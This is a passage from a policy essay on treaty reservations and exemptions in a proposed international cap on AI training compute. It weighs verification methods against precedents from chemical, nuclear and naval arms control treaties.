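Fully exempting one party can also make other countries' records harder to verify. If 1,000 chips were missing in France, the French government could say that a company had sold them to the exempt party. The MIRI draft requires the sender and the receiver to coordinate international transfers with the technical body, but a receiver outside the monitoring system would have no records for inspectors to compare with France's.

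The parties can contain most of this damage by counting the chips at the exempt site. If the site has declared 200 chips, and inspectors at the gate count the chips that enter and leave, a state cannot claim that 1,000 chips missing from its other facilities are there. The parties would still not know what the 200 chips were computing, but they could trust the records of the other facilities again.

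### Surprise inspections and outside intelligence

When the records are inconsistent, a party can ask for a challenge inspection. The MIRI draft would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours and allow up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. That is very few compared with the number of possible sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, which is about what 100 H100-equivalents need. Challenge inspections are therefore useful only when other evidence points to a particular building.

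Inspectors cannot enter an exempt building, even when evidence leads them to it. If a whole country is exempt, they cannot follow up any lead there.

The United States and China would lose less from each other's reservations than one might expect, because under the MIRI draft a challenge inspection would at first need the consent of both. Either could therefore refuse an inspection of its own territory without making a reservation. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected state no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but no state has yet requested one, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

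States can use satellites and spies without the consent of the state they are monitoring, so they can still gather intelligence under any reservation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) classifies inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers as methods that depend on access. It groups automatic location tracking and reporting by the chips themselves separately, because they depend on special hardware. An exemption from inspection removes the methods that need access and probably those that need special hardware, leaving other states with only the methods they can use by themselves.

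In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states acting alone can learn in broad terms what a rival is doing, such as how much it is investing in chips and power, but do not expect cyber attacks and spying to give reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centres. A satellite image of a large data centre cannot show whether the centre is being used to train a new system or to answer questions with an old one.

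The treaty also makes intelligence gathering somewhat easier. Parties to the MIRI draft promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote sensing, not to conceal activities deliberately and not to punish whistleblowers. A party could exempt a few sites from inspection but remain bound by these promises, so an engineer at one of those sites would have some protection for reporting a secret training run. If the party exempted itself from the whole verification system, the engineer would lose that protection. If the site were exempt from the cap itself, there would be no breach to report.

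### Can other checks fill the gap?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, provide the best argument against demanding full participation in every check. They propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features in the chips
- devices that copy the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programmes
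- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so losing one need not be fatal.

This argument is strong if an exemption removes only one layer of verification, but an exemption seldom does. Suppose each of the six layers has an even chance of catching a breach, independently of the others. All six would miss it once in 64 times. Without one layer, the other five would miss it once in 32 times, which is still a strong deterrent. But if the owner of an exempt site refuses all cooperation, the chip features, both kinds of device and the interviews are lost together. Whistleblowers and intelligence remain, and they would miss the breach one time in four. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but the layers are much less independent when one government can block four of them.

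Baker and colleagues also limit their proposal to the use of thousands of chips for several months. On the assumptions above, 2,000 chips running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the cap. Their argument for overlapping checks is therefore strongest for breaches well above 10^24 FLOP and weaker for an exempt site with a few hundred chips.

Overlap is more useful when a party accepts a different check in place of the one it refuses. Harack and colleagues describe a method that could suit a government with secrets to protect. As the chips work, trusted hardware produces a short code for each piece of data. The code does not reveal the data, but it lets the owner prove later that the data are unchanged. The owner then takes the data to a neutral data centre that both sides helped build and secure. Software there confirms that the data match the codes and tests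 whether the computation followed the rules. The other side learns only the result.

The owner could delay this last step until the information was less sensitive. Under a training cap, however, a delay would keep the other parties from discovering a breach until after the new system existed. The owner also could not refuse every visit, because the method depends on inspecting the hardware and then monitoring it continuously, so that each side knows nobody has tampered with it.

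#### How ready the methods are

Harack and colleagues expect that states could verify rules on data-centre computation after five years of serious effort, but do not think they could today. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term. Although most of the methods they survey need years of research, they argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. Baker and colleagues also think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get round the hardware layers until engineers have improved them.

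These studies disagree more about how much access governments would allow than about technology. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that states will want to check even very secret uses of AI without exposing the secrets. The more hopeful view depends on inspectors being able to walk in and count the chips, and a reservation against inspection removes that access.

On 24 November 2026, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues set out three approaches that could complement one another, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The group, which includes Chinese and Western researchers, says the mechanisms vary in maturity and still need more research and testing. For now, a party that keeps out foreign inspectors has few trusted devices to offer in their place, though the same reservation might do much less harm in five years.

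#### Military sites

The strongest demand for exemptions will probably come from armed forces and intelligence agencies. They face what Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the information that proves compliance may also help an enemy. An inspector who enters a military data centre to count chips might learn what the army uses them for, or see secret equipment in the next room.

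Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from advanced military hardware and other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can later examine the chips without seeing anything else. Governments that build this way now would have less reason to ask for exemptions. Harack and colleagues also recommend research on how to monitor data centres in movable containers, which armed forces could send to undisclosed locations.

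Scher and colleagues accept that sensitive sites may need more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, but they reject exempting these sites from verification. They also recognise that treating some sites differently could weaken the agreement if other parties thought it unfair. The risk is serious because the United States and China would have far more military data centres to protect than most other members.

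Harack and colleagues think that states could verify detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a very limited extent today, and to a limited extent even after five years of work. But a cap on training does not depend on such rules, because developers train large models in data centres, while a drone carries a model that has already been trained. A party could keep inspectors away from its drones without weakening the cap much, so an exemption for "military systems" is much easier to accept if it does not cover military data centres.

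### Three kinds of exemption

A party can ask to be exempt from the limit, from being checked, or from one method of checking. These exemptions have very different effects on verification.

A site that is allowed to train above the cap can still be open to inspection. Suppose a medical laboratory has permission to use up to 10^25 FLOP and admits inspectors. The inspectors can confirm that it stays within that amount, that it is doing medical work and that none of its chips are missing. The other parties have given up some of the restraint they wanted from each other, but they know how much. They would also need to know what happens to the finished model, since its owner could copy it to other sites.

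If a party is exempt from being checked, the cap still formally applies to it, but the other parties can't see whether it complies. They would have to plan for the worst case, which depends on the number of chips. A closed site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run 31 times the cap every 90 days. If nobody has counted the chips, the worst case has no clear upper bound, and the party can also claim that chips missing elsewhere are at the closed site. A closed site can therefore harm the pact more than an open site that is allowed to exceed the cap, even if the party promises to respect the cap at the closed site.

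An exemption from one method of checking may weaken verification very little if the other parties can still find out how many chips a site holds and whether it is using them for a prohibited run. For example, a party might refuse foreign visitors inside a building but accept sealed sensors there and inspectors at the gate. But if a party refuses foreign inspectors before anyone has built a device that its rivals trust, the refusal exempts it from being checked at all.

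## How arms control treaties have handled exceptions

When states gave up weapons because their rivals did the same, they had as much to fear from one another's exemptions as the parties to a cap on AI training would. They seldom relied on the general law on reservations to govern those exemptions. Negotiators usually prohibited reservations to the main duties and wrote the exceptions that important states needed into the treaty text. Some governments then made further exceptions for themselves through their own laws.

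### Treaties that prohibit reservations

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires its parties to destroy their chemical weapons and never make more. *Article XXII*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, provides that the convention's articles "shall not be subject to reservations". A state may make a reservation to the annexes if it is compatible with the convention's object and purpose.

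Article XV of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits reservations to the treaty's articles and their annexes, according to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists. It allows reservations to a separate Protocol, which contains the detailed procedures for inspections, if they are compatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

Under such a clause, a state's freedom to make reservations depends on whether negotiators put a duty in an article or a protocol. In the four-state example, D refused inspection of its military data centres. If a pact copied the test ban's clause and put the duty to admit inspectors in an article, D's reservation would be void, though D might still make a reservation about one type of camera listed in a protocol. If negotiators moved the main inspection duties into a protocol, perhaps to make them easier to update, they would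 unintentionally weaken the ban on reservations.

The ban on reservations has not kept states out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's status list, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*. States also still join the test ban treaty on these terms. Tonga signed and ratified it without a reservation on 7 July 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The treaty is not in force because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, but Article XV is hardly the main obstacle. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents mostly doubted that anyone could verify compliance and that American warheads would stay reliable without tests.

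The Senate objected in principle to bans on treaty reservations. When it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required President Clinton to inform every other party that the Senate kept its constitutional right to attach reservations despite Article XXII. Clinton certified that he had done so on 25 April 1997, four days before the convention entered into force. The notice did not change the convention. According to the FAS analysis, the Senate may attach conditions to its approval of the test ban treaty, but the United States cannot ratify if one of them is a reservation.

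The test ban's negotiators could be strict about reservations because the text already lets a state protect its secrets during an inspection. Under Article IV of the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996), an inspected state may take the measures it considers necessary to protect national security and unrelated confidential information. It must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance by other means, and it may not use this right to conceal a violation. The inspectors' report must describe how much access they received. The state cannot refuse the inspection, which goes ahead if 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members vote for it. A defence ministry therefore gets much of what it might want from a reservation, but other governments can see how often it restricts access and what it offers instead.

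The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 does not mention reservations, and this has caused little trouble. Some governments, including West Germany's, attached statements of interpretation when they joined. The omission did not prevent wide membership either, and Finke counts 190 member states. The largest exemption is in the treaty itself, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids all the others to acquire them. This limits how much reassurance the drafters of an AI pact can take from the treaty, because the states with the most to lose from equal rules were already favoured by the text and did not need a reservation. A cap that bound the United States and China like everyone else would give both of them a reason to ask for a reservation.

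### An exception in American law

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets no state refuse a challenge inspection. In October 1998, eighteen months after the convention entered into force, the United States enacted the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (published by GovInfo), which lets the President deny a request to inspect "any facility in the United States" if the President determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The Act also forbids sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad, so other parties would have to rely on analysis done in the United States.

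A reservation with this content would have been void under Article XXII. The United States did not need to file one, because a domestic law does not have to be submitted to a depositary, opened to objections or accepted by other states. But the law does not change what the United States owes the other parties, since Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from using its own law to justify breaking a treaty. If a President used the law to refuse a challenge inspection, the United States would be in breach, whereas a valid reservation would have made the refusal lawful.

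The exception's practical effect is hard to judge because challenge inspections have never been used. The United States has admitted inspectors routinely, and in 2023 it finished destroying its declared stockpile under their supervision. The exception may have done no harm, but it is at least as likely that it did some harm nobody can measure, since a government that suspected an American site would have had less reason to request an inspection, knowing the request could fail.

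A ban on reservations in an AI pact would therefore not be enough to keep military data centres open to inspection. A legislature could pass the same kind of law a year after ratification, and the other parties would learn how it worked only when inspectors were turned away. They would be better protected if they could read each member's implementing law before the pact entered into force.

### The security exclusion in nuclear safeguards

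The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It does not require this of the five nuclear powers. During the negotiations, industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their nuclear companies and expose commercial secrets, while American competitors escaped both. In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to the IAEA too, except those with direct national security significance.

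That offer became an agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1980. The United States lists the eligible facilities, and the agency chooses a few of them to inspect. An additional protocol, in force since 2009, gives the agency wider access but lets the United States apply a national security exclusion at its own discretion. West Germany and Japan both ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s, so the offer seems to have worked.

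A government that wanted to exempt its military data centres would most likely cite the exclusion of American weapons plants from nuclear inspections, but this is a poor precedent. The exclusion barely weakens the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the treaty lets the United States have nuclear weapons. Inspectors who entered one of those plants would find only weapons work that everyone already knows about. Under a training cap, a military data centre closed to inspectors could be used to hide exactly the training that the pact forbids. The comparison would hold only if the pact allowed the United States to train above the cap.

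### Reserving a right to retaliate

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their production or storage. France, the Soviet Union, Britain and many other states joined with similar reservations, under which the Protocol bound them only towards other parties and ceased to bind them towards an enemy that used such weapons first. The United States did not ratify until 1975, and it too kept a right to retaliate with chemical weapons.

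These reservations turned the prohibition into a promise not to use the weapons first. They fitted an interdependent duty quite well, because no state claimed a right to use them first. But they also gave every reserving state a lawful reason to make and store the weapons. The large stockpiles that states later agreed to destroy under the Chemical Weapons Convention were consistent with the Protocol.

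The Protocol's record in war is mixed. The main armies in Europe did not use gas against one another on the battlefield in the Second World War, probably in part because they feared retaliation. But Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s. Neither Ethiopia nor Iran could retaliate with gas on the same scale. France and Britain later withdrew their reservations, and the 1993 convention removed the right to retaliate by prohibiting chemical weapons "under any circumstances".

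A state might join a training pact but reserve the right to exceed the cap if another party did so first. Many governments would find this fair, and the law on breach of interdependent duties would give them a similar right anyway. But the state would have a reason to keep a large cluster ready, and inspectors would then have to watch chips that could break the cap within days. The threat of retaliation would also deter less than it does with chemical weapons, because a gas attack is obvious to its victims, while a state that trained a powerful model in secret might finish before anyone knew.

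### Five naval powers

The closest precedent in membership is the treaty that the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed in Washington on 6 February 1922. It limited capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), which were then so expensive that few states could build them. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The treaty capped each navy's replacement tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

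The every-party consent rule would clearly have applied to this treaty if the rule had existed in its modern form. Five states negotiated the treaty, and it took effect only when all five had deposited their ratifications. If any one of them gave notice of termination, the treaty would end for all five. These terms are clear signs that each state relied on the others. None of the three AI drafts has a comparable termination clause. Under each draft, the remaining parties stay bound when one leaves.

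The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no article on reservations, but it contained many exceptions. Britain kept the 41,200-ton battlecruiser *Hood*. The United States could finish two battleships if it then scrapped two older ones, and Britain could build two new ones if it scrapped four. Aircraft carriers were limited to 27,000 tons, but each navy could build up to two of 33,000 tons within its total allowance, using hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. The exceptions were tolerable because every party could count them. The treaty listed each navy's retained capital ships by name and tonnage, so a party could not later claim that an unlisted ship was covered.

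France added a statement when it ratified the Washington Naval Treaty in August 1923. According to the record of ratifications published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924), France declared that the tonnage ratios did not express the relative importance of the five powers' maritime interests and could not extend to other classes of ship. UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1922), an entry in a treaty database, lists this statement as a "Reservation". It probably was not one under the modern definition, because the treaty set total tonnages only for capital ships and carriers, so France was not excluding any duty it had accepted. Representatives of all five powers signed the record containing the statement, which would have made it awkward for any of them to object later.

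The statement mattered more in politics than in law. When the five powers met again in London in 1930, they tried to limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy would not accept these limits, so the negotiators put them in a separate Part III that bound only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan. This let France and Italy join the rest of the treaty.

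That arrangement kept all five states in the treaty, but it created a new danger, because France and Italy could now build freely in classes where Britain could not. The 1930 treaty therefore needed another exception, which made the limits less firm for the three states still bound by Part III. Under Article 21 in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, any of the three could increase its own tonnage if it considered its security affected by new ships built by a state outside Part III. It had to notify the other two, which could then make proportionate increases.

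In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty, which expired for all five powers at the end of 1936.

### The escalator clause of 1936

The United States, France, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India signed a replacement naval treaty in London on 25 March 1936. It limited the size and guns of individual ships and required governments to exchange building plans. Norman Davis, chairman of the American delegation, regretted that Japan and Italy had not signed and that the treaty did not reduce total tonnage (*Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, 1936).

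With Japan outside the 1936 naval treaty, the parties would accept limits only if they could escape them. The treaty contained five exceptions that depended on later events (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*; New Zealand General Assembly, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, official print, 1936).

| Article | Event | What a party could then do | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
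| 4(2) | A party to the 1922 treaty fails to accept a 14-inch limit on guns by 1 April 1937 | Mount 16-inch guns | None |
| 6(2) | Any power's cruiser building affects a party's security, in that party's opinion | Build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons that the treaty otherwise postponed until 1943 | Notice to the others |
| 24 | A party goes to war | Suspend any of its duties | Prompt notice |
| 25 | An outside power authorises, builds or acquires a ship beyond the limits | Exceed the limits on size and guns | Three months |
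| 26 | Another change of circumstances affects a party's security | Depart from its building programme for that year | Three months |

The exception for guns was the first to take effect. Britain wanted the 14-inch limit, largely to save money. A U.S. State Department cable describes the department's 1937 plan to ask Japan for the assurances needed to keep the limit. Japan refused, and the limit rose to 16 inches for everyone. Britain still built its 1937 battleships with 14-inch guns because it had needed to order the guns by late 1936, according to Navy General Board, a naval history site. The United States was on a later schedule, so it could give its new ships the larger guns. The exception applied equally to every state, but it helped the United States because it had not yet committed to the smaller guns. If a training cap rose automatically, the states with spare chips would benefit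 first.

Article 25 was the escalator clause proper. A party that wanted to exceed the limits had to notify the others, stating exactly how far it would go and why. The parties then had to consult and try to keep the departure small. After three months, each party could exceed the limits unless they had agreed otherwise. The text gave the other signatories no veto, although Navy General Board describes the right as depending on the agreement of all the signatories.

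#### What happened in 1938

By early 1938, Britain, France and the United States suspected that Japan was building battleships above 35,000 tons. On 5 February they asked Japan for its plans. According to a chronology on ibiblio, an online archive, they wrote that they would have to regard reports of these ships as authentic unless Japan gave explicit assurances to the contrary. Japan refused to disclose its plans because, according to *Navy Strength*, a newspaper report from that April on Papers Past, it held that a country with a weaker navy could not do without secrecy.

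The three governments had to decide whether an unanswered question was enough to trigger Article 25. Their officials met in London on 1 March. In *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, Johnson reported that the French could not establish with certainty that Japan had started building such ships, and that they feared the consequences of a first departure from the treaty. A week later, in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, Hull (1938) admitted there was "no completely convincing evidence" that Japan had breached the limits. He still wanted to invoke the clause, with no upper limit on size or guns afterwards.

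Hull preferred Article 26, which required only a change of circumstances affecting national security. That would have solved the problem of proof, but the article mentioned departures only from a party's building programme, so it is doubtful that it allowed larger ships. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull gave way and proposed to argue that Japan's silence left the parties "no alternative" but to accept the reports. Britain argued similarly in its formal note, as a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand shows. In early April, the Evening Post's *Japan Not Replying* (1938) reported that Japan did not intend to answer.

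The suspicion was correct. Japan had laid the keel of the *Yamato* in November 1937, and the finished ship displaced well over 60,000 tons. American and British officials had believed that the new ships would displace at least 43,000 tons, but they had still underestimated the *Yamato*'s size.

On 30 June 1938, as the three months ran out, Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol that raised the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. According to Hansard (1938), the record of debates in the British Parliament, this was more than Britain wanted but the lowest figure all three could agree on. Britain wanted smaller ships partly because its home dockyards could not take a ship more than 110 feet wide. It announced that it would not exceed 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European navies would do the same. The United States used the whole allowance for its *Iowa* class.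 Germany, which had its own naval agreement with Britain, signed a similar protocol on the same day.

The clause did some good. The United States at first refused any upper limit but later accepted one, probably because the treaty required it to consult before building. Without an exception, it might have left the treaty, which could also have ended the exchange of building plans. But the clause did nothing to restrain Japan, and the new limit reflected what the most ambitious member wanted more than what the others thought necessary. War began in Europe fourteen months later, so nobody found out whether the limit would have lasted.

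The dispute over evidence is the most useful part of this history for a training cap. The negotiators of the 1936 naval treaty clearly defined the trigger as an outside power authorising, building or acquiring a ship that exceeded the limits, but they did not decide who would establish that this had happened, or what to do if the outside power kept its shipyards closed. A clause that raised the training threshold when an outside state exceeded it would have the same problem, because that state would not have agreed to inspections. The parties would probably end up treating a refusal to answer as proof, as they did with Japan in 1938. They were right about Japan, but this approach would let a party that wanted a higher threshold get one by asking an unfriendly state a question it was sure to refuse to answer.

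Under Article 29 of the 1936 treaty, none of its provisions is a precedent for any future treaty, but diplomats can still learn from it.

### The existing treaty on AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. It requires parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not limit training. It permits only one reservation, which lets a federal state limit its commitments to what its constitution allows the central government to do.

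The convention's negotiators wrote much larger exceptions into the text. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". Parties also do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and national defence is outside its scope.

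A party can therefore join without a reservation and still leave most AI companies under whatever national rules it considers appropriate. This does limited harm to the other parties because the convention's duties are mainly integral. If one country protects its citizens poorly from a biased hiring system, citizens elsewhere keep their own protection. The same choices would make a training cap ineffective, since private companies carry out nearly all the largest training runs and armed forces are the most likely to want an exemption. Diplomats looking for recent wording on AI will find this convention first, but they should not copy its exceptions into an arms control agreement.

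### Does flexibility attract more members?

Arms control treaties give little support to the usual argument for allowing reservations, which is that they bring in states that would otherwise stay out. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits reservations to its articles and has 193 parties, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no provision on them and has 190. Japan did not sign the 1936 naval treaty despite its five exceptions. Italy did accede to the 1938 protocol that December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938), but it had promised to join the naval treaty as part of a wider settlement with Britain, so the protocol's higher limit may not have been the reason.

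The London Naval Treaty of 1930 is better evidence for flexibility. France and Italy would not have accepted its limits on cruisers, so the treaty put those limits in a separate part and let the two countries join the rest. But all five governments negotiated this arrangement, rather than France or Italy writing its own exemption.

Such comparisons cannot settle whether a right to make reservations would bring states in, because negotiators choose the clauses with particular members in mind. They may prohibit reservations when they already expect wide support, which would make strict treaties look more attractive than they are. Larger samples help with this, but the data must also bear on reservations. Koremenos and Nau's 2010 study, which Finke uses, covers notice periods for withdrawal in 86 agreements. The four months Finke proposes for an AI pact would be shorter than most of them. This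 is some evidence of how quickly states let one another leave, but very little evidence of whether reservations would encourage them to join.

The number of members is the wrong measure of a training cap's success. A pact among six states that held nearly all the chips, with no exemptions, would achieve more than a 60-member pact that exempted China.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The chemical weapons treaty is a better guide to regulating AI chips than the naval treaties. Battleships had one use and belonged to governments, whereas AI chips serve hospitals, banks and armies, and private companies own most of them. Many chemicals also have both peaceful and military uses, and inspectors regularly visit private chemical plants. But a chemical weapon leaves residues that inspectors can sample, and a nuclear test shakes the ground. A chip used for a prohibited training run is physically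 the same afterward as one used all month to answer customers' questions, so inspectors depend much more on records kept at the time. If an exemption removes those records, a later inspection cannot recover the missing information.

Warships were also slow to build. The 1936 treaty required four months' notice before a government laid a keel, and construction then took years, which left time for a three-month consultation. In three months, 10,000 H100s could exceed the proposed cap many times over. Under an escalator clause with the 1936 timetable, an outsider could finish training a model and put it to use while the parties were still discussing whether the outsider had broken the limit.

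The 1930 naval treaty let Japan keep the battleship *Hiei* for training sailors, on condition that it removed her side armour, one of her gun turrets and many of her boilers. After the naval limits lapsed, Japan needed until 1940 to turn her back into a battleship. Because such conversions were slow, negotiators could safely define an exemption by a ship's purpose. The owner of a data centre that is exempt because it only runs finished models could start training a new one within hours, with no visible change to the building, so the declared purpose offers little protection unless someone keeps checking how the chips are used.

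## Exceptions that could be written into the pact

If negotiators ban reservations, the treaty text still has to deal with the military laboratory and the medical project. Pellet set out the alternatives to reservations in a 2000 UN report. A restrictive clause narrows a duty for every party, while an escape clause lets a party suspend a duty temporarily. An exclusionary clause lets a state opt out of a provision, and an optional clause lets it opt in.

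Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but left out underground tests, which were hard to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground and continued for decades. Developers under a training cap would also move towards whatever the text left out, so a general exception has to be safe even if everyone uses it. An exception for clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents roughly meets that standard, but one for "military computing" would not.

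### Banning, listing and confining reservations

A full ban on reservations needs nobody to administer it, but it fails when a state gets the same exception another way, such as through a declaration about what a word means or a domestic law like the American one on chemical inspections. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea prohibits reservations unless it expressly permits them, and it allows declarations only if they do not purport to change the convention's legal effect.

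Article 298 of the same convention lets a state exclude a short list of dispute categories from compulsory settlement, including disputes about military activities, and it can do so without the other parties' consent. China excluded every category on the list in 2006. When the Philippines brought a case about the South China Sea in 2013, China refused to take part, partly because it thought its exclusions covered the dispute. The tribunal disagreed on most of the claims, and China rejected the award.

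A list of this kind prevents arguments about whether a state may have an exception, but not about how much the exception covers. A listed exception would need numerical limits. For example, it might let each party keep inspectors out of military sites that together hold no more than 50 H100-equivalents. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, those chips would need about eight months to reach the training cap. Every party could use the exception without asking, so negotiators would have to choose a limit they could accept for their worst rival.

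A pact could also follow the chemical weapons and test ban treaties and confine reservations to technical annexes or a protocol. This would be dangerous with the 2025 drafts, because Scher and colleagues leave the precise definition of an AI chip and the methods for monitoring chip factories to an annex. A state that could make a reservation to that annex could change the definition to keep its own chips off the register. Control over the annexes also matters later, because the book draft lets the conference of all parties revise them on the council's recommendation. Only annexes on inspection procedure should be open to reservations, and definitions and quantities should be in the articles.

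### Optional protocols

An optional protocol is a separate agreement that a state may join in addition to the main treaty. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, for example, a state must accept at least two protocols but may decline the others, so the protocol banning blinding laser weapons binds only the states that accepted it.

Optional protocols let each state choose which duties to accept. This suits duties that work without full participation, such as a hotline, but fails when the protocols depend on one another. A state that accepted the training cap but not the protocol on inspections would be exempt from being checked, which is the most damaging exemption. States would therefore have to accept or reject the cap, the chip register, the monitoring of chip use and the inspections together.

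### Larger training runs by vote

Article IV of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* lets two-thirds of the agency's Executive Council authorise particular activities above the cap. If the fraction refers to all 15 members, approval takes ten votes. If it refers only to those present, seven votes are enough at a meeting with the minimum attendance of ten. The permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto, so the Executive Council could approve a large American training run against China's vote.

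The MIRI draft gives the decision to its technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto. Neither country could then outvote the other, but the two could trade approvals for each other's projects while a French application waited.

Both drafts offer these exceptions for activities, not for particular states, so a developer in any member country could benefit. But neither draft sets a maximum size for an authorised run or an end date for the permission. Both also require the Director-General to deem the activity safe. For a medical model of 10^26 FLOP, that would mean predicting its abilities before training. Nobody can do this with confidence, which is why the drafts count FLOP instead.

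Approving training in stages would reduce the problem. The agency could permit a tenth of the computation, test the partly trained model and then decide whether to allow more. The drafts already let the supervising body ask for copies of a model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

### Different inspections for sensitive sites

Under Article VII(5) of the MIRI draft, the technical body adapts its checks to each data centre based on how likely the site is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. A military site may therefore get lighter checks, with more sensors and fewer foreign visitors. The book draft has a similar provision but does not describe the lighter checks.

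Other members might think this unfair, as Scher and colleagues admit. They would have some reason to, because the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. The two countries would be strict with each other for the same reason they need a pact, but both would want light checks on their own armed forces.

Article VII(3) requires the owner to switch off chips if the available methods cannot give enough assurance that they are not doing prohibited work. Inspectors or other approved means must then confirm that the chips stay off. This safeguard keeps a lighter inspection from becoming an exemption. However, the veto seems to cover this decision too, so the United States could block an order to shut down an American military data centre. The safeguard would be much stronger if no council member could veto a decision about its own sites.

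The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent for checks from outside a building. At certain former missile factories, inspectors could not enter the site but could weigh and scan large vehicles as they left, since a missile would have to leave on one. A trained model can leave a data centre through a cable, so inspectors at the gate could count the chips that went in and out but would need sensors inside to learn whether anyone had trained a model.

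### Waiting for a higher cap, or leaving

A state that fails to get an exception can wait for the rules to change. Finke proposes a five-year pact, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap of 10^24 FLOP. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions, they may extend the pact by two years or end it. Finke mistakenly classes such conditions as reservation provisions. They would change the cap for every party, so the pact could ban reservations and still allow the cap to rise.

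A state unwilling to wait can withdraw. This is the only opt-out that a ban on reservations does not affect, and it frees the state from the whole pact. Both 2025 drafts require twelve months' notice, while Finke recommends four. The notice periods differ because they are meant to protect different parties.

Finke imagines an outside state that has enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so members that could leave on four months' notice would be free to train by the time the outsider was ready. If the notice period were longer, members would still be bound while the outsider caught up.

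The drafts' twelve-month notice period protects the remaining members because the departing state must give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment in that time. Without that duty, even a long notice period would give little protection, since a state with 100,000 H100s could exceed the cap within hours of leaving the pact. Four months might be enough for the chips alone, because the MIRI draft allows parties 120 days for the initial move of all their large clusters into declared facilities, but chip factories would take longer to dismantle.

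The same duty makes withdrawal useless in Finke's scenario. A state that left because an outsider was catching up would have to give up the chips it needed to stay ahead. A great power would probably stop complying and keep its chips instead, since nobody could easily take them. A joint response would be safer. Both drafts let the Director-General change the training threshold at once if waiting would pose a security risk, and the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The drafters probably had a lower threshold in mind, but the wording also allows a higher one. Since the members could respond together this way, twelve months is the better notice period.

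Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI, and cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But that treaty let a party end it on two years' notice, as Japan did. Omitting the clause also might not keep a determined state in the pact. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, the state could argue that the nature of the pact implied a right to leave. It would then have to give twelve months' notice, but would not have to surrender its chips.

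A state can also add a reservation late by leaving a treaty and rejoining with the reservation attached. Bolivia left the UN's main drug convention at the start of 2012 and rejoined a year later with a reservation that allowed people to chew coca leaves. Too few states objected to block it. A training pact would need a rule against leaving and rejoining to add a reservation.

Scher and colleagues mention ways to make leaving harder still, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips. These would strengthen the pact once it was in force, but they would also make it harder to negotiate, because a state will demand more exceptions before joining a pact that is harder to leave.

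### Which provisions can bear an exception

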